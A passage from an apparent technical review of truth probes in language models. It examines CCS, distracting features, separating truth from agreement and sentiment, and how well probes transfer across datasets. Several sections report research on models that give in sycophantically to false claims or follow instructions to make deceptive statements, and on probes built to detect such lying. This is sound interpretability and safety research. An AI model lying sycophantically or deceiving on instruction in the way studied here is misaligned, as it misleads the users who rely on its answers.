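[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. This includes the case where both are 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01. The loss rises to 0.25 if both are 0.5, and to 1.45 if both are 0.9.

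A probe could also reach zero loss by detecting the last word and calling every "Yes" text true. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they score each probe both ways and keep the higher accuracy. This uses a little label information, but they suggest that conjunctions could identify the "true" end without labels.

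CCS did well in one test that separates truth from the model's output. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent when they prompted it directly, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes from a single model.

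### Why other features satisfy the loss

Let *y* be +1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". Truth is then *y* in the "Yes" text and −*y* in the "No" text. Suppose the prompt also gives some person's answer, *v*, coded in the same way. Agreement with that person is *v* in the "Yes" text and −*v* in the "No" text. The topic is the same in both texts, so it cancels when we subtract one activation from the other. The words "Yes" and "No" differ in the same way for every question, so subtracting the averages removes their effect. If *y* and *v* are balanced, what remains is

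2*ya* + 2*vc* + noise

where *a* is the loading vector of truth and *c* that of agreement. The two terms have the same form, so consistency under negation can't tell them apart. Principal component analysis (PCA) of these differences returns whichever of *a* and *c* is longer, provided that the vectors are perpendicular and *y* and *v* are uncorrelated.

Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that a probe can have zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. The probe only has to output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. They also prove that any probe, even an imperfect one, can be made to give any desired set of answers without changing its loss, by replacing *p* with 1 − *p* on the questions where its answers differ from the desired ones. This second theorem requires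 a small correction to the confidence loss, which otherwise favours low probabilities over high ones.

The theorems show that the loss doesn't single out truth, but they don't prove that CCS will find something else. They allow any function of the question, whereas CCS fits a linear probe. Apart from chance patterns in small datasets, a linear probe can only find features that activations encode linearly. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the feature CCS finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimiser.

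### Distracting features

Farquhar and colleagues then tested label-free methods on prompts with added distractions. In the crudest test, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt, after the word "positive" or "negative". On activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50 percent. PCA and a clustering method detected the random word instead. CCS results varied with the random starting weights, and many of its probes detected the word perfectly.

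This result is surprising because the random word is the same in both texts of a pair. If the word only added a fixed vector to the activation, subtraction would cancel it. The difference between the "positive" and "negative" texts must therefore depend on which word follows. So the features that could be mistaken for truth include interactions between the answer and anything else in the prompt, as well as natural candidates such as agreement.

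The experiment with Alice's opinion of the reviews is more realistic but harder to interpret. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match. The prompt also includes a statement that everyone copies Alice's answers, which makes agreeing with Alice the more probable continuation. Agreement, word matching and probability are therefore perfectly correlated in this design. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, a similar effect appeared only when Alice repeated the opinion several times.

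In another version, Alice gives no opinion on the final example but has a habit of answering wrongly whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer on company texts, while PCA mostly gave the right one. This experiment is weaker evidence of failure than the others, because the texts in each pair have the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'". If Alice always answers wrongly about companies, the text with the wrong choice is literally the true one.

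Probes trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the correct answers, but the label-free methods failed to select the right feature. CCS also agreed with PCA more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, even though PCA ignores logical consistency. This suggests that CCS's results come mostly from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss adds little.

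### Natural rivals and combined methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Some, such as CCS, PCA and "bootstrapped" prompting (which reuses the model's earlier answers as examples), use no labels. Another trains a probe on labelled examples of an easy task, such as comparing two numbers, in the hope that it will transfer to harder tasks.

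The first task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem from a benchmark called GSM8K. Canavan and colleagues gave one solution, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature:

| Added feature | What changes | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt mentions that a professor gave this answer | Falls by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
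| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

None of these features correlates with correctness, so none would bias a difference in means computed from labels. Without labels, a method can find one of them instead of truth because that feature moves activations further than truth does, and Canavan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is the most prominent of the three. Part of the drop may also come from reasonable inference, since a professor's answer is normally evidence and nothing in the prompt indicates that this professor is right only half the time.

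Two other tasks used naturally occurring features. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except ensembles of PCA probes matched political leaning better than factual correctness. In Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. The answers from every such method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as or better than the labels for sexual explicitness.

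The ensembles combine the scores of up to 256 probes, weighting each probe either by its agreement with the others or by its performance on number comparisons. Canavan and colleagues confirm in a blog post on the same work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), that the PCA ensembles avoided political leaning on LIAR but not the rival feature on Civil Comments. Training one probe on both the CCS loss and labelled number comparisons did not solve the problem on either dataset. Labels for one kind of truth therefore give limited protection against a strong rival feature in another kind of text.

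*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a more targeted fix, which groups the pairs into clusters and subtracts the averages within each cluster. If one cluster consists of all the prompts where the professor favours the first solution, *v* is constant there and the subtraction removes it. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the sycophancy version of GSM8K and found no appreciable improvement over the usual subtraction.

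The subtraction should also remove truth if every claim in the training data is correct, because *y* is then constant. CCS and PCA performed significantly worse in that case. But when every claim was incorrect, they did as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. This result may occur because the model's confidence still varies from claim to claim, so activations still vary along the truth direction.

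Political value statements have no correct answer, but when the methods were tested on a mixture of these and mathematics, their confidence was about the same for both. Bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

### Sentiment

Film reviews can't be used to separate truth from sentiment, because a probe could classify every answer correctly just by detecting whether the answer's tone matches the review's.

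*From Isolation to Entanglement* measures how well methods separate sentiment from another concept when the correlation between the two is controlled. It generates about 380,000 sentences from a grammar, each labeled for sentiment, domain (such as news or science), voice and tense. It then repeats sentences that are both positive and about science until the two properties reach a chosen correlation. A method's score is the correlation between a concept and the feature that best tracks it in activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

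Labelled probes scored highest at correlations up to 0.9. Their scores were stable up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. The decline agrees with the earlier calculation that a probe puts more weight on an unlabelled feature as its correlation with the label grows. Sparse Shift Autoencoders, which learn from differences between texts, had lower scores that stayed flat even at a correlation of 1.

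At that point, the positive sentences were exactly the ones about science, so a flat score can't mean that the training data separated the two concepts. A feature that represents the sum of two balanced, uncorrelated concepts has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them, so a method can get a moderate score on both by merging them.

The study also changed the feature for one concept and measured the effect on the others. It defined selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the summed effects on all values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and autoencoder types. With about eight other values in the sum, a typical side effect was 15 to 50 percent of the intended effect. Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently make the side effects worse.

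Changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interact. Each one affected several concepts on its own. Manipulating a feature that detects sentiment and little else can therefore still change the domain of a text.

Removing a sentiment direction from a truth probe may not free the probe of sentiment. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) uses emotional stories to derive a direction in Qwen3-4B for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is). A probe for the sentiment of film reviews had an AUROC of 0.909, and removing the valence direction and retraining the probe lowered this only to 0.907. Removing random directions lowered it less, so the valence direction did carry some sentiment information, but other directions carried nearly all of the same information.

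None of these sentiment experiments includes truth as a concept. A suitable dataset would be easy to write. "Vaccination eradicated smallpox" is cheerful and true, "Everyone aboard the Titanic survived" is cheerful and false, "Most people aboard the Titanic died" is grim and true, and "Nobody survived the Titanic" is grim and false. With equal numbers of each kind, sentiment would not bias the difference in means for truth.

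### Agreement with a false claim

The usual sycophancy comparison can't separate truth from agreement, even though it includes cases where the model endorses something false. It compares a model that gives in to a false claim with one that keeps correcting it. Every response that agrees with the claim is therefore false and every response that disagrees is true, so the correlation between agreement and truth is −1.

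Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared such factual cases with cases in which a model abandons a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. Opinions of this kind are neither true nor false, so a factual probe that transfers to them must be detecting agreement, or something else that the two kinds of case share. The AUROCs differed between the two models:

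| Model | Factual probe on facts | Factual probe on opinions | Opinion probe on opinions | Opinion probe on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the notation above, the difference in means is proportional to *c* − *a* for facts and to *c* for opinions. Baez and colleagues found a cosine of 0.84 between the two directions in Gemma, as one would expect if the vectors for truth and agreement were perpendicular and the truth vector were about two thirds as long as the agreement vector. The cosine in Llama was −0.11, which perpendicular vectors cannot produce. Either truth and agreement overlap in Llama or the two datasets differ in some other way. Baez and colleagues matched the datasets for features such as length and topic but expect subtle differences to remain.

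### Crossing agreement with correctness

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used a better design. They varied whether the user's claim was correct and sorted responses into four groups by whether they agreed with the user and whether they were correct. The questions came from simple arithmetic and from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, and the model had to know the answer without a suggestion.

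One study computed a direction for genuine agreement (agreeing with a true claim) and another for sycophantic agreement (agreeing with a false one), each as a difference in means from all other responses. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 but had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25. In the middle layers, each direction detected its own behaviour with an AUROC above 0.97. The same pattern appeared in models from the Llama and GPT-OSS families.

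Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately. A model with one direction for agreement and one for truth would give the same result. If the four groups are equally common, genuine agreement lies along *c* + *a* and sycophantic agreement along *c* − *a*. When *c* and *a* are perpendicular, the cosine between these sums is

(|*c*|² − |*a*|²) / (|*c*|² + |*a*|²)

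A cosine of 0.99 means that the truth vector is about 7 percent as long as the agreement vector, and a cosine of 0.07 means that it is about 93 percent as long. On this reading, the early layers represent whether the response agrees with the user, and the middle layers also represent whether it is correct. The same ambiguity arises between affirmative and negated truth in Bürger and colleagues' model.

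Interventions don't resolve whether the mechanisms are separate. Adding the sycophantic direction made the model agree with more false claims and hardly affected its agreement with true ones, which Vennemeyer and colleagues take as evidence of separate mechanisms. But suppose that *c* pushes the model to repeat the user's claim and *a* pushes it to answer correctly. Adding *c* − *a* then pushes it to repeat the claim and to answer incorrectly. Both effects increase agreement with a false claim, but they oppose each other and can cancel when the claim is true. Two shared directions could therefore also explain the selective effect.

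The experiment separates truth from agreement because it includes all four combinations of true or false with agreement or disagreement. Truth is still confounded with probability, since the model can already answer the questions correctly and so gives the correct answers a higher probability.

### Holding agreement fixed

Ying and colleagues kept agreement constant and varied only whether the model abandoned its own answer. In their conversations, a user who claims to be an expert discusses a multiple-choice science question with the model. In a sycophantic lie, the user prefers a different answer from the one the model first gave, and the model switches to it. In the matching honest case, the user prefers the model's original answer, and the model keeps it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe that detected agreement instead of truth could not distinguish them.

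Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements nevertheless performed close to chance on these lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Differences in agreement within the test set can't explain this failure, but a reliance on probability might. The model wrote both kinds of answer itself, so both were probable in context, and a probe that relied on probability could no longer tell them apart.

Another possibility is that the expert persuaded the model. Llama-3.3-70B switched its answer in only 8.5 percent of cases, and less often when it was confident or originally correct, as a person with genuine doubts would. If the model no longer treated its first answer as correct, a truth probe should not flag the second one as a lie. Restricting the data to questions that the model first answered correctly gave similar results, but the expert could also have persuaded the model that a correct answer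 was wrong.

The failure was smaller in base models, before they were trained as chat assistants. Probes trained on ordinary statements reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In Qwen models, the alignment between probes fell only when the researchers used a much stronger penalty on large probe weights, so the size of the effect depends on how the probe is trained.

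*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) disputes the inference that sycophancy and lying use different mechanisms. In the twelve models it tests, 40 to 87 percent of the attention heads ranked most important for one behaviour are also ranked most important for the other. In the most important shared heads, the directions for the two behaviours have cosines of 0.43 to 0.81. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, had found only limited overlap between sycophancy and earlier truth directions. The first paper attributes this to differences in prompt format. Partial alignment between the sycophancy and lying directions would be expected if sycophancy changes truth and agreement together. If the vectors for truth and agreement were perpendicular and equally long, their sum would have a cosine of 0.71 with each.

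### Instructions to deceive

Ying and colleagues' second test separates literal truth from what the user expects. They took true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell and added the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". False statements are consistent with this instruction, so the researchers labelled them honest and labelled true statements as lies.

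A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, so the probe had partly learned literal truth backwards. Training on this dataset alone couldn't prevent this, because "honest" and "false" are the same label in it. Only a mixture with ordinary statements can separate the two. A single probe that works on such a mixture must rank true statements above false ones in ordinary contexts and below them after the instruction to be dishonest, so it measures something closer to honesty towards the user than to factual correctness.

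In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements honestly, neutrally or deceptively. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled only 10 percent of affirmative statements correctly, down from 97 percent. Not every model complied, and Mistral-7B still labelled 92 percent correctly. Linear probes could predict the model's "True" or "False" output under all three instructions, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in Llama.

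Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps its factual information and reverses the answer in later layers. Ying and colleagues cite the same work as showing that probes follow the instructed output instead of the facts. The experiment doesn't firmly support either conclusion, because each instruction had its own probe, trained to predict the model's output. When a model always lies, its output is the exact reverse of the truth, so a probe that predicts the output also predicts the truth once its answers are flipped.

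The models did not always follow the deceptive instruction, which makes it possible to separate truth from output. Llama labelled 32 percent of negated statements correctly under that instruction. If true and false labels were about equally common, the correlation between truth and output was only about −0.35, and a regression on both could estimate a separate loading vector for each. Long and colleagues did not fit such a regression. They did find that the deceptive instruction shifted Llama's activations on statements about cities most sharply around layers 10 to 15, while the honest and neutral instructions gave similar activations. However, the shift may represent the instruction itself, without any change in how the model represents truth.

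### Which pairs researchers have separated

| Pair | Design | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and probability | Pool affirmative and negated statements | Common belief still accompanies truth |
| Truth and agreement | Cross agreement with correctness, or hold agreement fixed | Correct answers are more probable when agreement and correctness are crossed |
| Agreement and sentiment | Add praise for the user to some responses | Praise is only one kind of positive tone |
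| Truth and sentiment | Add praise independently of whether the user's claim is correct | The tone of the claim itself doesn't vary |
| Probability and agreement | No direct test | Alice's opinion was also the likelier answer |
| Probability and sentiment | No direct test | Either could explain a result attributed to the other |

The two rows on praise come from Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found that the direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with the directions for both kinds of agreement at every layer. That is fairly good evidence that agreeing with users differs from flattering them, but little evidence about whether a truth probe would score good news higher than bad news.

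Studies that compare more than two of these properties usually use a separate set of texts for each. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's axis for judgments with one for valence and one for objective truth. The valence axis comes from 80 emotionally loaded words and the truth axis from a task about the order of letters. Truth and valence never vary within the same set of texts, so correlating scores along the axes can reveal overlap but can't estimate the effect of one property with the other held fixed.

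Testing every combination of truth, probability, agreement and sentiment would take 16 conditions if each property had two levels. The hardest conditions to write pair a probable but false claim with a speaker who rejects it, because the context has to make the claim likely without making the rejection surprising. None of the experiments above covers all 16 conditions, so the truth directions they report may still be mixed with the properties they left uncontrolled.

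## Tests of whether truth probes work on new datasets

A probe that detects a correlate of truth should fail on texts where the correlation changes. Researchers therefore test truth probes on datasets that differ from the training data in topic, wording or task. They often arrange the results in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal entries show how well a probe separates true from false when it is trained with labels from the test dataset.

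### What an entry shows

Let *w* be the weights of a probe trained on dataset A. In dataset B, let δ be the average activation of true items minus that of false ones, and let *S* be the covariance matrix within each group. If the scores are normally distributed, the entry for A and B is

AUROC = N(*w* · δ / √(2*w*ᵀ*Sw*))

where N(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The numerator measures how much further true items lie along the probe's direction than false ones. The denominator measures the noise in comparing two items.

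An entry can be high even if the two datasets have dissimilar truth directions. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and *w* is at 80 degrees to δ. The AUROC is 0.99 if the averages for true and false items are 20 units apart, and 0.73 if they are 5 units apart. A probe trained on B itself would be almost perfect in both cases.

An entry near 0.5 can mean that *w* and δ are perpendicular, that B is very noisy along *w*, or that the model doesn't distinguish true from false items in B at all. The diagonal entry for B helps rule out the last possibility. An entry well below 0.5 shows that the probe has found something that separates true from false items in both datasets but whose relation to truth has the opposite sign in B.

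Some studies report accuracy instead of AUROC, and accuracy also depends on the probe's cutoff. If all the activations in B shift along the probe's direction, the probe may rank every item correctly but still label them all true, which gives 50 percent accuracy on a balanced dataset. A misplaced cutoff alone normally can't push accuracy below that, so lower scores indicate a reversal.

Wording alone can also make a classifier succeed on a new dataset, or make it give the wrong labels there. *How High Is 0.6?* trains classifiers on the words and letter sequences of one of Marks and Tegmark's datasets and tests them on another. A text classifier trained on number comparisons labelled only 49 percent of Spanish translations correctly, so wording can't explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes did so well on the same test. But a text classifier trained on "larger than" sentences got every "smaller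 than" sentence wrong, because the same number words now go with the opposite label. On this test, the LLaMA-2-13B probe scored 7 percent and the 70B probe 55 percent. Wording alone could therefore explain why the 13B probe's labels were mostly reversed.

### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a linear probe on LLaMA-2-7B-chat's activations for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The probe classified 82 percent of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly but only 54 percent of the answers in eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63 percent accuracy on those eight datasets.

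They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, and tested them on the same eight datasets, which cover three other kinds of task: sentence completion, short factual questions and summarisation. Average accuracy rose to 69 percent with logistic regression and 70 percent with the difference in means. In this setup, asking the model gave 65 percent, and a cutoff on the answer's probability gave 61 percent. The difference in means reached 77 percent in Mistral-7B, well ahead of both alternatives, but in LLaMA-2-13B-chat it reached 74 percent, only about one point better than asking the model.

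The variety of training data mattered much more than the amount. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, while adding more kinds of tasks generally improved accuracy. The bias formula from the earlier section on labels predicts this, because more examples of the same kind leave a correlate's bias unchanged, whereas varied datasets reduce it if the correlate goes with truth in some and falsehood in others.

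Testing a probe on new datasets can't rule out a feature that correlates with truth in all of them. One candidate is writing style, because Liu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write false answers for datasets that lacked them, such as TriviaQA. But four of the test datasets (SciQ, Story Cloze, HellaSwag and COPA) come with their own wrong answers. The difference-in-means probe averaged 72 percent on these and 69 percent on the other four, so style is probably not the main explanation. Plausibility is harder to rule out. In Story Cloze, the "correct" ending is the one that makes sense, which has little to do with factual truth. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect, the probability cutoff scored 72.5 percent and the probe scored 71 percent.

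*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the same initial failure in eight models. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, and training on several datasets together again fixed the problem. The paper's average excludes a fourth test dataset, HaluEval, where scores fell below chance, because the paper concludes that the direction was present but pointed elsewhere. That is a sensible interpretation of below-chance scores, but excluding the dataset makes transfer look better than it was.

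### From simple statements to exam questions

Varied training data may be unnecessary if the training statements are clean enough. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements about six topics, then tested them on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for very different material. All four types of probe beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was harder on three topics. The probes also transferred to MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TriviaQA, and questions and summaries based on a passage in the prompt.

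Two details make these results more convincing. Adding worked examples to the MMLU prompt generally improved the probes, and giving three of the five examples wrong answers made almost no difference, so the probes were scoring the final answer rather than the general truthfulness of the prompt. Probes trained on simple statements also ranked MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This is surprising because training on the test dataset usually gives the best results. The model probably hasn't learned many of the MMLU answers, so the labels may not reliably match what its activations represent.

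Such a probe was only moderately useful for filtering out wrong answers. Bao and colleagues sampled answers to TriviaQA questions, and 55 percent were correct. The probe accepted 80 percent of all the answers, and 64 percent of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 93 percent of the correct answers but also about 65 percent of the wrong ones.

Another test checked whether a probe could create a truth direction from the text alone. In a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

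### Negation and model size

In the best-known failure, Levinstein and Herrmann's classifier for LLaMA-30B did worse than chance on negated scientific facts. They then added negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of the test statements, but accuracy on negated facts was still only 53 to 60 percent. The reverse test, with negated facts in the training data and negated company statements as the test set, gave 57 to 63 percent. This is weaker evidence against a truth representation than it appears, because the 550 negated company statements made up only about 3 percent of the training data in the first test. A label for whether the subject and property match would still have had a correlation of about 0.93 with truth, so training barely penalised a probe for relying on the match.

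Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to the model instead of the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success:

| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
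| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The trend is clear, but part of it may come from the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues tested each model at only one layer, layer 12 or 13 in all the smaller models. Poulis and colleagues found that the general truth direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct becomes dominant only a few layers after that, so some of the failures might disappear at a later layer. Larger models also don't always do better. Marks and Tegmark trained a difference-in-means probe only on affirmative city sentences, and its accuracy on negated ones was 75 percent in LLaMA-2-13B but 37 percent in LLaMA-2-70B.

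Bürger and colleagues' general and polarity-sensitive truth directions explain why probes fail on negated statements, so these failures do not show that a model represents truth separately for affirmative and negated statements.

### Errors in a model's own answers

In most of the tests so far, researchers supplied the text. Other studies let the model answer questions freely and train a probe to predict whether its answers are correct. Confidence is a more serious confounder in these studies, because models tend to assign higher probability to their correct answers than to their mistakes.

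Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested four versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets, which covered factual questions, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning, film reviews and gender stereotypes. They found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it is applied to. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to probe is "Hartford", not the end of the sentence. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, probing the answer instead of the end raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on arithmetic.

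For the transfer matrix, Orgad and colleagues used the layer and token that worked best on each test dataset. They scored each entry as the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever was larger, so a complete reversal counted as perfect transfer. Most entries were above 0.5, but few were higher than the AUROC of a baseline that used only the model's output, specifically the lowest logit (the raw score behind a token's probability) among the answer tokens. The exceptions were mostly datasets that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles. They concluded that models have several skill-specific encodings of truthfulness.

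Given the comparison with logits, this kind of transfer is poor evidence that the probes measured anything beyond confidence. They may still have done so, because two detectors with the same AUROC can be right about different answers. Adding the logit as a second predictor would test this directly. Correctness may also have different correlates in different datasets. On WinoBias, which tests stereotypes about occupations, a model is likely to make most of its mistakes on sentences that contradict a stereotype. A probe trained there could partly detect the stereotype, which would be useless for arithmetic.

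Newer results also suggest that confidence transfers better than a trained activation probe. *TriLens* (2026) compares hallucination detectors on four benchmarks. Azaria and Mitchell's activation classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.778 on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.678 on the others. A detector that measures how uncertain the model's predictions would be at each layer averaged 0.907 and 0.848.

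### Seven tasks with different probes

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric explanation of such failures. They collected answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven datasets:

- TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which mostly test general knowledge
- SQuAD, where a passage contains the answer
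- BioASQ, which covers biology
- SVAMP, which has simple arithmetic problems
- GSM8K, which has harder mathematical word problems

Another language model judged whether each answer was correct, and a logistic regression probe learned to predict the judgment from the activation at the end of the answer. Results were similar at two layers and two token positions.

Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge datasets but generally transferred poorly between these and the biology or mathematics datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the similarity between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes exceeded 0.7. Pairs with higher cosine similarity tended to transfer better. The correlation was 0.59, so cosine similarity accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in transfer.

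Azizian and colleagues then trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These were as accurate as the ordinary probes, but the probes for different tasks used mostly different activation dimensions. Most pairs shared less than 15 percent of their dimensions, though the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30 percent.

Azizian and colleagues ran two further tests of whether a task's truth direction can be recovered from the other tasks. In the leave-one-task-out test, a probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. In the span test, they used the seventh task's labels to fit a weighted sum of the six other probes, which also did worse than the task's own probe. They concluded that the seventh task's direction lies outside the space spanned by the others, and that models have several irreconcilable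 geometries of truth.

Calling the directions in the first result orthogonal overstates how different they are. Their cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, whereas the cosine between random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions rarely exceeds 0.05. More importantly, all of these comparisons use readout vectors, which depend on the noise in each task as well as on how activations differ between true and false statements.

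Suppose, for example, that in each of three tasks, true statements add 1 to each of three dimensions and false statements subtract 1, so the loading vector for truth is always (1, 1, 1). The noise has a standard deviation of 5 in one dimension, which is different for each task, and 0.5 in the other two. The best probe for each task nearly ignores the noisiest dimension, so the three probes are approximately (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0).

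| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between any two probes | 0.5 |
| AUROC of a probe on its own task | 1.00 |
| AUROC of a probe on another task | 0.71 |
| AUROC of the best weighted sum of the other two probes | 0.71 |

The probes in the example have low cosines, transfer poorly and fail the span test, even though truth moves activations identically in all three tasks. Sparse probes have the same weakness. The earlier readouts (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1) both recovered truth perfectly from the same activations, although they share no dimension. In real activations, the "noise" would include anything that varies within a task, such as biological vocabulary or the size of the numbers in a sum. Comparing the differences in means across tasks would detect a shared loading vector in this example, but only because nothing else in it correlates with truth.

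A single probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than seven separate probes, and adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about as well, which points towards a shared direction. Azizian and colleagues count this as further evidence of orthogonality, because they expect overlapping directions to interfere when added. But directions interfere only if they oppose one another, and adding seven identical probes gives a probe with the same direction.

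Probes still fail on unseen tasks, and restricting them to be linear does not explain the failure. Azizian and colleagues combined 16 small neural networks with a component that chose among them for each answer. This combination did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks, even when they tuned its settings on the seventh. They also tried to set a cutoff that would accept at most 30 percent of the wrong answers on an unseen task. The most cautious method of setting it accepted 9 percent of wrong answers on average, but only 24 percent of correct ones.

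### Harder statements

Azizian and colleagues' tasks differ in topic, format and difficulty all at once. Poulis and colleagues varied difficulty more systematically, using statements about the locations of cities and arithmetic equations. The last column shows how much of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at layer 25 lies along the probe's direction:

| What the statement requires | Example | Share of variance |
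|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | 17.0% |
| Negation | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | 13.6% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| Counting among two cities | Exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France | 3.3% |
| Counting among five cities | Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany | 1.1% |
| Two counts among six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece | 1.1% |
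| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts transferred well to negation, conjunction and counting among two cities, but badly to longer lists. Training on two-city lists, a harder task than single facts, didn't solve the problem. The resulting probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested probes on lists of the same length, most of the drop in performance came at three cities, with little further decline at four and five. This suggests that counting causes the difficulty more than length does, because a model can check a two-city list without counting, by testing whether both cities are in the country.

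Transfer between arithmetic tasks was also poor. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three operations. But a probe trained on one operation averaged 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of city statement, so it transferred better to geography than to harder arithmetic. This would be unexpected if each skill had its own truth direction. A simpler explanation, based on the AUROC formula, is that true and false city statements are so far apart that even a poorly aligned probe can separate them.

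Poulis and colleagues argue that the five-city failure can't come from the model's lack of ability, because truth is linearly decodable in that task. The AUROC of 0.82 is weaker evidence of ability than they suggest, because a model with only a rough sense of how many cities are in Germany would do better than chance. They also did not compare the probes with the model's own answers.

### Asking the model to judge correctness

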